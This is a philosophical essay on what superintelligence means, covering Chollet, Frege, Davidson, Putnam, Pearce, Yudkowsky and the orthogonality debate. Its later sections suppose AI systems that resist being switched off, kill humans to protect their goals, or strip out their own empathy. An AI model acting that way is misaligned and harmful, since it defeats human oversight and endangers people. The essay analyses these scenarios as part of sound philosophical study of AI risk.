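*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, distinguishes intelligence from skill. It defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the new tasks. If two students who know no algebra take the same course, and one masters it after ten lessons and the other after fifty, the first is more intelligent by this measure, even though both end up equally skilled.

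On this view, the example system could erase all its knowledge of mathematics and be as intelligent as before, provided it kept the ability to relearn the subject. It could show this by relearning mathematics in an afternoon. If it lost that ability too, it would become less intelligent, at least in mathematics. A system that kept all its knowledge but could never learn anything new would be highly skilled but have almost no intelligence. Losing mathematics might also slow the system down in learning physics, but some of this delay would not count against its intelligence, because it would be starting with less knowledge.

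Chollet did not offer this as a definition of superintelligence, and it would be a strange one by itself. A machine that knew nothing but could learn anything in a minute would qualify even before it could do anything. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) makes the more modest claim that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence, and expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. People who worry about what a machine might do need to know both what it can do today and how fast that could change.

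The table below applies the definitions to the example system, on the assumption that its other abilities are unharmed.

| Definition | Disuse | Deletion, can relearn | Deletion, can't relearn | Senses cut off | False belief about one enormous number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: "all" activities | Superintelligent | Not until it relearns | Not superintelligent | Superintelligent, if "can" includes what it could do once reconnected | Strictly, not superintelligent |
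| Bostrom: "virtually all domains" | Superintelligent | Superintelligent, if mathematics is one domain | The same | Doubtful, as many domains require current facts | Superintelligent |
| Future of Life Institute: "essentially all" tasks | Superintelligent | Probably not until it relearns | Probably not | Doubtful | Superintelligent |
| U.S. Senate bill: "most domains or tasks" | Superintelligent | Superintelligent | Superintelligent | Superintelligent, if it is easy to reconnect | Superintelligent |
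| Sanders and Casar: "broad range", or able to disempower humanity | Superintelligent | Superintelligent | Superintelligent | Superintelligent, if it is easy to reconnect | Superintelligent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI score | 100% | 89% until it relearns | 89% or less | No score unless the questions reach it | About 100% |
| Legg and Hutter: Υ | High, if it responds to outside rewards | Slightly lower | Lower | That of an agent acting blindly | Almost unchanged |
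| Chollet: efficiency of learning | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged, but with nothing new to learn from | Lower, if evidence can't correct it |

The false belief makes little difference under most of these definitions, because they depend on how much a system gets right overall, and this system is wrong about only one number. That number is the value of its own reward, which is the number most important to its goals. A mistake about it could affect everything the system does without noticeably lowering its score on a general test.

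### Savant systems and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel report, divides "hyperintelligent" AI into superintelligences and savant systems. She counts chatbots such as ChatGPT among the savants because they far outdo us at some things but struggle with tasks, such as counting, that most adults find very easy. If the example system is no longer a superintelligence because it has lost mathematics, but is still brilliant at everything else, it would be a savant system and remain hyperintelligent.

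Real AI systems have also been uneven in the opposite way, doing very well at mathematics while lacking abilities that most adults take for granted. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 in 2025, it earned the full 10% available for mathematics, where GPT-4, from 2023, had earned 4%. But GPT-5 earned nothing for storing new memories, visual reasoning, or avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

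Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we should expect such profiles. They call the well-known pattern of most people's abilities "familiar intelligence". AI has a different architecture and history, so it is likely to be a "strange intelligence", with superhuman insight in some areas and errors in others that few humans would make. They therefore warn against reading too much into a single failure. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be excellent at classifying images, just as people who fall for optical illusions can generally see well. By the same reasoning, a machine that fails at arithmetic could still have outstanding general intelligence.

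They go further and deny that general intelligence can be reduced to a single scale without arbitrary choices. In their view, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are vastly many possible goals and environments. Anyone who wants a single number must sort them into types and give each type a weight. One set of types and weights might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give a very different figure. They propose dropping the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

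The three-family example shows when this objection applies. Before the loss, the system scored 0.9 and humans 0.5 in every family, so the system came out ahead whatever the weights were. After the loss, the system falls behind humans if mathematics has a weight above one half, and we have no principled way to choose between a weight of 0.4 and one of 0.6. So it can make sense to call a system superintelligent without a single scale if it beats humans at everything. But once a system has lost a field, people have to choose how much that field counts, and they can reasonably choose differently.

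Studying how abilities correlate across people would not give us the right weights. Fourati notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, which suggests a common factor, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any such factor is real. Even a strong correlation would not show what happens when one mind loses one ability, since its other abilities might be unaffected.

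### Whether the word matters

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore says he thinks some writers on AI risk have abused the word "intelligence". He discusses an imagined superintelligence whose programmers tell it to make humans happy, and which decides to put everybody on a dopamine drip while they scream in protest. If a person proposed this in earnest, he writes, most of us would question their sanity, yet the people who tell the story call the machine superintelligent. Loosemore complains of a "hijacking of definitions", in which defenders of such scenarios answer critics by adopting a technical sense of "intelligence" that fits the machine, such as Legg and Hutter's definition. He says scientists may replace an ordinary word with a more rigorous one only if the new version sheds light on the old, and he thinks Legg and Hutter's doesn't.

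His complaint resembles Pearce's objection to calling an ignorant paperclip maximiser superintelligent. It would apply even more strongly to a system that had come to believe its own reward was the largest number there is. The complaint seems right as a point about usage, since hardly anyone would call such a system highly intelligent, whatever its score on a weighted sum.

But the danger of a machine doesn't depend on what we call it. A machine that can take over a power grid is dangerous to people who live nearby even if it doesn't deserve to be called intelligent. Legg and Hutter similarly say that their own measure is meaningful whether or not one considers it a measure of intelligence, because an agent with a high score would be powerful and flexible. The second test in the bill by Sanders and Casar is consistent with this reasoning, since it covers any system able to disempower humanity,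 however foolish the system may be in other respects.

This reply doesn't answer all of Loosemore's case, because he also predicts how such machines would behave. He argues that the imagined nanny contains a contradiction, because it knows that its reasoning can go wrong but treats its conclusions as beyond question even when people point out the error. He predicts that a machine built this way would detect the contradiction and redesign itself to remove it. If the prediction is correct, the dangerous machine in the story would not stay dangerous for long. It may well be wrong, since a system can know that it is fallible and still act on its best guess, as people do every day. But refuting it requires showing that a mind can have a serious defect in one part of its thinking and remain formidable in the rest.

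## Whether anything can think without logic or mathematics

Some philosophers hold that a bad enough defect in a mind's logic would leave no mind at all. If they are right, a system that lost its logic would stop being a superintelligence because it would stop thinking. The argument has five steps:

1. Logic sets standards for thinking.
2. Nothing counts as thinking unless it meets those standards at least in part.
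3. So anything that thinks is at least somewhat logical.
4. A superintelligence must be able to think.
5. So a system that has entirely lost its logic is not a superintelligence.

*Frege on the Relations between Logic and Thought* (Evnine 2019) attributes steps 1 to 3 to Gottlob Frege, the German mathematician who did most to create modern logic. It names the American philosopher Donald Davidson as someone who held the same view more recently. To apply the argument to the example system, we would also have to show that losing mathematics means losing logic.

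Hardly anyone denies that logic sets standards for thinking, but philosophers differ about what those standards achieve. Frege said that logic tells us how to think if we want to reach the truth. Evnine objects that this works only for people who start with true beliefs, since logic can help make beliefs fit together but can't make them true. For example, someone who believes that all fish are mammals and that trout are fish ought to conclude, falsely, that trout are mammals.

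Step 4 is easier to deny. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends only on what an agent achieves, so a system could score well on it without doing anything that deserves to be called thinking.

### Frege's logical aliens

The main support for step 2 comes from a thought experiment in the foreword to Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). Frege was attacking philosophers who took the laws of logic to be generalisations about human psychology. On their view, he said, the law that every object is identical with itself would mean that people in 1893 cannot take an object to be different from itself. In that case, other beings might think by other laws. Frege imagined meeting beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours. His opponents could only report that one set of laws holds for those beings and another for us, whereas Frege would call it "a hitherto unknown type of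 madness".

Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, reconstructs as a dilemma Frege's reasons for calling these beings mad rather than saying that they just think differently. Suppose they tell us that a certain stone is not identical with itself. If their judgment conflicts with ours, the two cannot both be true, and anyone who accepts this is already applying a law of logic to both sides. If it doesn't conflict with ours, they are only making noises that we don't make, and so they don't disagree with us.

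The dilemma also applies to the idea that a superintelligence might outgrow our logic. Descartes similarly thought that God could have made contradictions true, although human minds cannot conceive how. But if a machine's conclusions conflict with ours, it shares enough logic with us for one side to be wrong. If they don't conflict, we have no reason to regard its output as conclusions. A superintelligence might well find mistakes in our logic, but correcting them would not mean thinking by unrelated laws.

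Frege's readers disagree about whether his aliens think badly or do not think at all. Mezzadri (2018), in *Logic, Judgment, and Inference*, argues that Frege allowed for illogical thought but should not have. Yet if any lapse in logic meant that someone was not thinking, logic could not set standards for thinking, because no thinker could fall short of them. Step 2 avoids this problem by requiring only partial success in following logic. Similarly, someone who serves into the net is still playing tennis, though they would not be if they ignored the net, the lines and the score.

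Conant draws a more radical conclusion, which he finds in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. He thinks nobody has given the words "illogical thought" a meaning. If so, "illogical thought is impossible" has no meaning either, since denying nonsense produces more nonsense. On this view, logic does not limit what we can think, because there is nothing beyond it to think. *The Logical Alien*, a volume edited by Miguens (2020), continues the debate over whether our logic is one form of thought among many or the form that any thought must have. Spinelli, who reviewed it, suggests reading it as a commentary on Conant's paper. Whichever side is right, nobody has yet described a system that reasons with no logic at all.

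### Davidson on having beliefs

Frege's aliens reject a law of logic, while Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, considers what it takes to have any beliefs at all. Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to the book that Davidson thought a belief means what it does only because of its place in a network of other beliefs and desires. Suppose a machine reports that there are twelve trucks in the yard, but also denies that there are any vehicles there, expects to find the yard empty, and isn't surprised by anything it sees on arrival. We would have little reason to think its report expressed a belief about trucks. If all its states were this disconnected, nothing would make any of them a belief about one thing rather than another. So a creature must be largely consistent to have beliefs.

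To explain how people can deceive themselves and act against their own judgment, Davidson distinguished accepting a contradiction from accepting two contradictory statements while keeping them apart. A man may believe that he is a careful driver and that he caused three accidents last year without considering the two beliefs together. Davidson therefore pictured the mind as a set of partly independent structures. The example system could be divided in the same way if it came to believe that its reward was the largest number there is. It would believe in one part of its mind that this number has no successor, and in the rest that every number has one. Its beliefs about trucks and bridges would be unaffected.

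*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* objects that nothing Davidson says about interpreting other people supports this view of the mind, although the view might still be true. A wildly inconsistent creature might have beliefs even if nobody could work out what they were. Davidson answers that we have no other concept of what beliefs are really like. Being able to look directly at a machine's internal states does not supply one, because to decide that a state is a belief about trucks, a tester would have to see how it affects the machine's other states and its actions. The tester would still be identifying the belief by its place in a network.

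### Whether any law of logic is beyond revision

The American philosopher W. V. Quine held, most famously in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), that no statement is immune from revision, not even a law of logic. Euclid's geometry once seemed beyond doubt as a description of space, but physicists gave it up when they accepted general relativity. Hilary Putnam at first agreed with Quine, and even argued that quantum mechanics requires us to give up a traditional law of logic (Öberg 2011, *Hilary Putnam on Meaning and Necessity*). If we can give up any law, it seems that no law is necessary for thinking.

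Putnam (1978), in *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth*, looks for an exception, a truth that it would never be rational to abandon. His candidate is a deliberately weak version of the principle of contradiction. The usual version is that no statement is both true and false, while Putnam's "Minimal Principle of Contradiction" is only that not every statement is both true and false. Before Einstein, nobody could have described the theory that would replace Euclid's geometry. But we already know what theory would replace the minimal principle, because anyone who rejects it must accept every statement and its negation. No future discovery could make it rational to believe that theory, which predicts that Putnam's hand has five fingers, that it has seven, and that it has neither five nor seven.

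Putnam then had second thoughts, which he published as two notes at the end of the paper. In February 1977 he wrote that the principle might still be open to revision, because we could give up the ordinary concepts of truth and falsity. Intuitionists, a school of mathematicians who work with proof instead, do something like this. By December he thought this argument failed. He argued that one conditional statement would still be beyond revision: if we don't have to give up those concepts, then not every statement is both true and false. He added that it can never be rational to accept what he called the "Absolutely Inconsistent Rule", which permits us to infer anything from anything.

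This rule also shows why it matters little whether a superintelligence has to think. A machine that applied the rule freely would conclude both that cutting the red wire will disarm a bomb and that cutting it will set the bomb off. Its world model would support every plan equally, so it could not choose well among them, and it would score badly even on a measure of results alone. The rule would not help a system that wanted to be convinced that its reward was at the maximum either, because the system would be equally convinced that its reward was zero.

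Quine could accept all this and still be right that most laws of logic can be revised individually, though not all at once. Someone who revises one law has to rely on others while doing so. Putnam borrows a comparison from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who noted that people used crude tools to make better ones. Putnam also credits Aristotle and Saul Kripke with the point that nobody could argue us out of logic altogether, because any argument would depend on it. He recognizes that this explains why no argument could overthrow all the laws of logic, but not why they are true.

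### Living with contradictions

Davidson's divided mind keeps its contradictory beliefs apart. In classical logic, the standard kind, bringing them together would be disastrous, because a single contradiction implies every statement whatever. Suppose a system's records state both that a vault is locked and that it isn't. The system can then reason as follows:

1. The vault is locked, and the vault is not locked.
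2. The vault is locked. (This is half of line 1.)
3. Either the vault is locked or the moon is made of cheese. (This follows from line 2, since an "or" statement is true if either part is.)
4. The vault is not locked. (This is the other half of line 1.)
5. The moon is made of cheese. (Line 4 rules out the first part of line 3, which leaves the second.)

Any other sentence could take the place of the one about the moon.

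Paraconsistent logics block derivations of this kind. In a system that the philosopher Graham Priest published in 1979, some statements are both true and false. If "the vault is locked" is one of them, lines 3 and 4 are both true, but line 5 can still be simply false, so it doesn't follow. Losing this inference is a serious loss, because we find a fault in a machine or a suspect in a murder by ruling out alternatives. The system also loses modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", if it keeps the classical definition of "if p then q" as "either not-p or q". To keep that rule, logicians have to define "if" differently.

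Paraconsistent logics show that a mind can hold contradictions and still think. But they satisfy Putnam's minimal principle, since they are designed to stop a few contradictions from making every statement true.

People also keep contradictions from spreading to their other beliefs without changing their logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found that the axioms in Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* contradicted each other. By the derivation above, the axioms implied that two and two make five. Frege had worked with them for years without coming to believe anything like that, because nobody draws every conclusion that follows from their beliefs.

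Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1981) proposes that a creature with beliefs must make some of the sound and obviously useful inferences from them, but need not make all of them. If it made none, we could not predict anything it did from what it believed, and there would be no point in saying that it had beliefs. If we required all of them, no finite being would count as having beliefs. Cherniak calls this condition of limited information and resources the "finitary predicament" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Resource Bounded Agents*).

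A superintelligence would have the same problem. One way to test whether 200 independent statements are consistent with a further claim is to check every combination of true and false. There are 2^200 combinations, or about 1.6 × 10^60, and a machine that checked a billion billion a second would need about 5 × 10^34 years. Better methods are often much faster, but a mind with millions of beliefs could never check them all against each other in every way. Cherniak (1983) adds that philosophers, including Quine, have tended to idealise memory as well, but no human would meet a standard for thinking that allowed no forgetting.

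The weakness of Cherniak's standard is that "some" is vague. A system that only ever inferred "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold" would make some sound inferences, but we would hesitate to say it thinks. So if a system lost its powers of inference one at a time, there might be no exact moment when it stopped thinking.

### Following a rule and believing it

Losing logic could mean forgetting facts about logic or losing the ability to draw conclusions. *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895, illustrates the difference. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but it doesn't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant a further statement, that if the first two are true then the sides must be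 equal. The tortoise agrees and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles now needs another statement, that if the first three are true then the sides must be equal, and so on without end.

Achilles goes wrong by treating a rule of inference as another belief. The tortoise already has enough beliefs but fails to draw the conclusion from them. Frege recognised something similar. Conant points out that Frege wrote the rules of inference for his formal system in ordinary prose, because the system depended on them and so could not express them.

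A system could therefore delete every statement about logic that it knows and reason as well as before. A six-year-old who hears that the picnic is off if it rains, and then sees rain, knows that the picnic is off without having heard of modus ponens. A system that kept its logic textbooks but lost the ability to draw conclusions would be much worse off, in the same position as the tortoise. Knowledge about logic is still useful for checking one's own reasoning, which matters most to a system that is about to rewrite itself.

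### Whether mathematics is different

Frege would have extended the argument to mathematics. He believed that arithmetic is part of logic, and in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) he doubted whether anyone who denied its basic laws could think at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege*, he did prove some of the basic axioms of number theory from a few logical notions, but his theory of extensions was seriously flawed. (The extension of a concept is the collection of things it applies to, and Russell's contradiction arose from Frege's assumptions about such collections.)

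Even if Frege had completely succeeded in deriving arithmetic from logic, it would not follow that a thinker must know arithmetic, because people don't know everything that follows from what they know. His success would also mean that a system that forgot arithmetic but kept its logic could work arithmetic out again from a few definitions.

Ordinary logic can express some arithmetic without numbers. To say that there are exactly two trucks in the yard, a system can say that there is a truck there, that there is a different truck there, and that every truck there is one of these. It could handle twelve trucks the same way and prove, without numbers, that seven trucks and five others make twelve. But its statement about twelve trucks would need 66 clauses just to say that each truck is different from every other, and a statement about a million trucks would need about 500 billion. Numbers are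 so useful partly because they make such long statements unnecessary.

How much a system would lose depends on which part of mathematics it forgot. Losing number theory, the study of whole numbers and especially primes, would harm its work in cryptography and pure mathematics but not its ability to think. Most people can think without ever learning number theory.

Losing arithmetic would be much more disabling for an engineer or an economist, but people can think without it too. Researchers found that the language of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people, has no words for exact numbers. The Pirahã still hunt, plan, argue and raise children.

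A system that could no longer tell more from less would have a more serious problem. Decision theory's ideal agent can't choose between two actions if it can't tell which has the higher expected utility. A ranking of outcomes is enough when the agent knows what each action will lead to, but not when it has to gamble. In crazy88's example, the sure million dollars has an expected utility of 1,000, and the even chance of three million has an expected utility of 750. If we raise the utility of three million from 1,500 to 2,500, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but the gamble's expected utility rises to 1,250, making it the better choice. So an agent that gambles sensibly must somehow take account of how much better one outcome is than another.

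A system can compare quantities without knowing any mathematics. A pair of scales compares weights with no knowledge at all, and animals choose between a safe patch of food and a risky one without explicitly multiplying probabilities. The ability to compare quantities can be built into a mind in the same way as modus ponens, so a system could erase all its mathematical knowledge and still have this ability.

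### Leaving calculation to a tool

A system might also forget arithmetic and hand every calculation to an outside program, but it would still have to draw some conclusions itself. Suppose it is deciding whether to send twelve eight-tonne trucks across a bridge that can hold 90 tonnes, and they would all be on the bridge at once. It asks for the total weight, and the program returns 96 tonnes. If the system can't compare 96 with 90, it can ask whether the load is too heavy, and the program returns "yes". The system still has to conclude that it should not send the trucks. It could ask the program what follows from "yes", but then it would have to draw a conclusion from that answer too, which is the tortoise's problem again.

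The system also has to ask the right questions. If it only asks about the weight of empty trucks, the program's answer won't include their cargo. The system would also be bad at noticing errors. If a misplaced decimal point turned 96 into 9.6, a person with a rough sense of size would see that twelve trucks can't weigh less than two of them. The system could protect itself by putting the same question to a second program and checking whether the answers match, which only requires telling "same" from "different". But anyone who controlled both programs could make it believe any answer they chose.

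Such a system can think whether or not the program counts as part of it. With reliable tools, it might outperform human engineers, much as a company can build bridges under a director who never does a calculation.

The argument therefore proves that a superintelligence needs some working logic, in that it must draw some conclusions and treat some things as ruled out. It does not prove that a superintelligence needs mathematical knowledge. The example system would fall below this minimum only if its loss damaged the processes it uses to draw conclusions. Forgetting theorems would not do that, but deleting its knowledge and leaving it unable to relearn might, if the system used the same processes to learn and reason. A small child meets this minimum, so a system could stay well above it and still know too little to design a bridge.

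## Whether a superintelligence must know what pleasure and pain feel like

Drawing sound conclusions does not require ever having been in pain. Pearce holds that a mind which does not know what pain feels like is still not a superintelligence, however well it reasons. His argument from the 2013 discussion has five steps:

1. Conscious experience, including pleasure and pain, is a fundamental feature of the world.
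2. A superintelligence understands the fundamental features of the world.
3. Nobody understands pain without knowing at first hand what it feels like.
4. Anyone who knows this at first hand is moved to prevent pain, in others as well as in themselves.
5. So a superintelligence would not wantonly cause suffering.

The word "wantonly" allows for surgeons, who hurt their patients to help them, but rules out a paperclip maximiser that kills people for the few grams of iron in their blood. The first three steps concern what a superintelligence must know, and by themselves they imply that it must have felt pain. Only step 4 concerns how it would behave.

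Step 1 is the easiest to accept if "fundamental" is meant in Pearce's sense, which implies nothing about what a system can do. Most of the dispute is about the other steps.

### Full-spectrum superintelligence

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) calls a mind that passes his test a "full-spectrum superintelligence". Such a mind has mastered mathematics and physics, and it also knows how a great range of conscious states feel. His slogan for this is "Turing plus Shulgin", after Alan Turing, who founded the theory of computation, and Alexander Shulgin, a chemist who invented psychedelic drugs and tried them on himself. Pearce calls a system with only Turing's kind of knowledge a savant, a tool or malware. He thinks calling it generally intelligent would be like calling a person intelligent who could never grasp basic arithmetic.

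The comparison is doubtful. Ignorance of arithmetic would cause errors throughout a system's work, but it is harder to say where a system that has never felt anything would fail. Pearce's example is the work of people who explore unusual states of consciousness by experimenting on themselves. An unfeeling system could not do this work, so it would not meet Good's standard, which covers all intellectual activities. It could still meet Bostrom's standard of "virtually all domains". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote Bostrom's remark that his definition is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. Step 2 is therefore true on some definitions of superintelligence and false on others.

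Pearce argues that feelings are not just one more field of study, because nothing would matter without pleasure and pain, and a mind that can't tell what matters can't be superintelligent. He imagines a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. Surgeons there still give their patients anaesthetics, but the drugs are a waste of money because nobody would suffer without them. This illustrates well why anaesthetics matter in our world. But the imagined surgeons are just as skilful as ours, so it also illustrates how competence might survive without any feeling.

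Pearce doesn't think such a world is really possible. He points out that if experiences had no effects, they could not cause us to talk about them, and we do talk about them. This is a strong reason to think that consciousness affects what human brains do. It leaves open whether something else could have the same effects in a machine, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings.

Pearce also believes that ordinary digital computers will never have minds that feel. A brain processes the colour, shape and movement of a ball in different places, yet we see a single moving ball. Explaining how this happens is called the binding problem, and nobody has fully solved it. Pearce proposes that quantum effects lasting less than a million-billionth of a second bind these features together, and that no program running on an ordinary computer could produce the same unity. He admits this is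 a conjecture, but says future instruments could test it. He leaves open what quantum computers might someday do.

If the conjecture is right, the argument gives no reason to think digital machines would be safe, because a computer that cannot feel pain cannot be moved by it. Pearce would refuse to call that computer a superintelligence, but this would not limit what it could do. His reason for doubting that it could overpower us is instead that predicting people's actions in time to stop them switching it off would take too much computation.

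### What Mary learns

Much of Step 3's appeal comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white screen, she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they look at a ripe tomato. One day she leaves the room and sees a tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that had never felt pain could know every physical fact about toothache without knowing what it feels like.

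Lawrence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains an ability instead of a fact. She can now recognise red when she sees it, remember it and imagine it. Books could not have given her these abilities, just as reading about balance cannot teach someone to ride a bicycle. On this view, a system that had never felt pain could know every truth about pain and lack only the ability to imagine it.

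But Mary also seems to learn a truth. When she sees the tomato, she may think, "So this is what other people have been seeing", and that thought could be false, for instance if her colour vision is abnormal. Some philosophers therefore say that she learns an old fact in a new form, like someone who knows that a glass contains water and then learns that it contains H2O. Jackson later gave up his argument.

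The debate about Mary matters less to a superintelligence than it might seem, because Mary can predict everything before she leaves the room. She knows which shades people will confuse, what they will say about tomatoes, and what she will say when she sees one. In 1982 Jackson believed the felt qualities of experience have no effect on the physical world. If so, not knowing them could never make a prediction wrong. Pearce believes they do have effects, but then Mary's complete physical knowledge already includes those effects, and her predictions are just as good.

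Real systems don't start with complete knowledge, so first-hand experience might help them. People often predict how someone will take bad news by imagining how they would take it themselves. A system with no feelings would have to work this out from evidence, which might need more data or more computing. Vets do something similar when they judge a horse's pain from the position of its ears and the tension around its eyes, without knowing what it is like to be a horse. Pearce could answer that every vet has been in pain. But that would only make experience a useful shortcut, and a system that greatly exceeded humans at learning might not need it.

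### The three feats

Yudkowsky replied to Pearce in 2013 that a system can model, predict and manipulate creatures that feel pain without having the machinery that makes them feel it. He argued that a paperclip maximiser could work out how much Pearce wants to be happy and why Pearce finds happiness so hard to describe, and could predict everything Pearce did.

Pearce might insist that the superintelligence still doesn't know happiness, because it has never been happy. Yudkowsky answered that if understanding a motive requires having it and being driven by it, then no human understands paperclip maximising, because anyone who did would be making paperclips. Yet people can describe quite accurately how a paperclip maximiser would behave.

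Pearce partly accepted the parallel. He said that if there is a feeling of "clippiness" unrelated to pleasure, then humans are partly ignorant too, and the remedy is to add a module to our brains that lets us feel it. But he saw no evidence that any such feeling could make things matter. He described a man whom experimenters have conditioned, with electrodes in his reward centres, to value paperclips above all else. If they then gave him drugs that block pleasure, he would stop finding paperclips appealing and realise that their value had come from his own brain chemistry. This is plausible for creatures that value things because they enjoy them, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, which only compares numbers of paperclips and has no enjoyment for a drug to block.

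Yudkowsky also tried to show what anyone who thinks this system impossible would have to deny. He listed three feats, none of which requires caring about paperclips:

- predicting how many paperclips a given course of action would produce;
- finding courses of action that would produce a great many;
- finding designs for minds that would be good at both.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a case in which somebody offers humanity goods of overwhelming importance in return for paperclips. We could work out how to make paperclips in huge numbers, and we wouldn't forget to harvest food in the meantime. A superintelligence could do this better. If it can find the plan that yields the most paperclips, an engineer can connect its answer to machines that carry out the plan, and the whole arrangement is then a paperclip maximiser. A program doesn't need to feel anything about two plans to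 pick the one that yields a billion paperclips over the one that yields a million. So anyone who says that no superintelligence could have this goal must say that some factual question about paperclips is too hard for it.

This shows that such a mind is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people use arguments for the mere possibility as if they supported something stronger, and that this exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly calls it highly unrealistic to separate intelligence from values completely, because in living things the two evolved together to support survival and growth. Both criticisms affect how worried we should be, but Pearce's claim that a superintelligence *must* know what pain feels like still fails, because one possible exception is enough to refute it.

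### Whether knowing pain means caring about it

Step 4 says that a superintelligence that knows exactly what pain feels like will try to prevent it. Pearce answered Shminux's example of the psychopath by pointing to mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who watch a hand stroke someone else's cheek feel the touch on their own. Someone who felt every blow they struck would be unlikely to hit people for fun. Pearce thought that psychopaths lack this kind of knowledge and make the factual mistake of believing that they are the centre of the universe. Shminux replied that psychopaths may know that other people are just as real and simply put themselves first.

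The mirror-touch example makes step 4 more believable by changing what "knowing at first hand" means. A dentist who once had a toothache knows what toothache feels like, though he feels nothing when he drills. If this is enough for understanding pain, a superintelligence could understand it in the same way and remain unmoved. If understanding requires feeling the other person's pain as it happens, nobody understands toothache except while they have one. Few people would accept so strict a standard, and a superintelligence would hardly need to meet it. Steps 3 and 4 seem plausible together only because "knowing at first hand" can mean either thing.

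Even feeling another's pain doesn't always lead to kindness. A person with mirror-touch synaesthesia who can't bear to watch an accident victim can look away. Similarly, a system able to rewrite itself could remove the link that makes it feel others' pain and continue acting as before.

One participant in 2013 argued that a paperclip maximiser would suffer whether or not its designers intended it to. To predict people accurately, it would need detailed models of them, and a detailed enough model of a person in pain would itself be in pain. Part of the paperclip maximiser would then know from experience what pain feels like.

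Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would quite likely create some conscious models, since it would have no reason to avoid doing so. But he pointed out that an accurate prediction need not copy the process it predicts. His example was the Goodstein sequence, a series of whole numbers that can become enormous but always ends at 0. A program that calculates every term and reports the last one gives the same answer as a program that just prints 0. Similarly, a system might predict that a burned man will scream without reproducing everything that happens in his brain.

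Even if its models of people did suffer, the system could keep them in a separate compartment, as Shminux argued in reply to Pearce. Another participant compared such a system to a thrown rock, which wouldn't change course if someone painted "suffering is wrong" on it. With such models, a paperclip maximiser might cause a great deal of suffering merely by thinking about people, which would be a reason to fear it more.

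Some of Pearce's own evidence also counts against a tight link between feeling and motive. He noted that drugs can produce bliss without desire if they stimulate certain opioid receptors while the brain's dopamine system is not working, and that the reverse treatment can produce desire without pleasure. If so, a mind could know bliss firsthand and not want more of it. Yudkowsky was unsure whether a state that left no wish to repeat it would count as happiness. Some patients on morphine report that they still feel pain but that it no longer bothers them.

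Pearce held that agony is different, because being disturbing is part of what agony is. He argued that masochists enjoy pain because it releases the brain's natural opioids, and that they stop enjoying it if a drug blocks these. He may well be right that nobody is indifferent to their own agony. But step 4 is about other people's agony, and there Pearce relied on the claim that it is irrational to favour a weak preference over a strong one. He objected to Jane's hamburger on the same grounds, since her preference for the burger is weaker than the cow's preference for staying alive. He thought Jane would make the same mistake if she kept drinking tonight although she would badly want not to have a hangover tomorrow. One critic objected that Jane will suffer the hangover herself, but not the cow's death. Knowing what pain feels like does not settle the moral question of whether Jane is mistaken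 about the cow.

### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

Perhaps a superintelligence could answer the moral question by reasoning, even if it had never felt anything. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways greater intelligence might make a system kinder: it might find kindness useful, keep a kind disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They regard each as insufficient or unlikely unless somebody designs the system with kindness in mind.

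Müller and Cannon are more sympathetic to the idea. They argue that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a system would need general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. To escape our control, a machine would have to think like the general, and then it should also be able to ask whether its goals are worth having.

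Müller and Cannon give the example of a hugely improved Go-playing program. People who worry about such a machine assume it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that stabbing a human hurts them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could consider all these thoughts but would not necessarily accept them, since greater intelligence also makes a system better at rejecting false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the program will correctly conclude that keeping a promise is no better than breaking it, other things being equal. It will agree that sparing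 people is better if the word means "involves less suffering", but it won't care about that.

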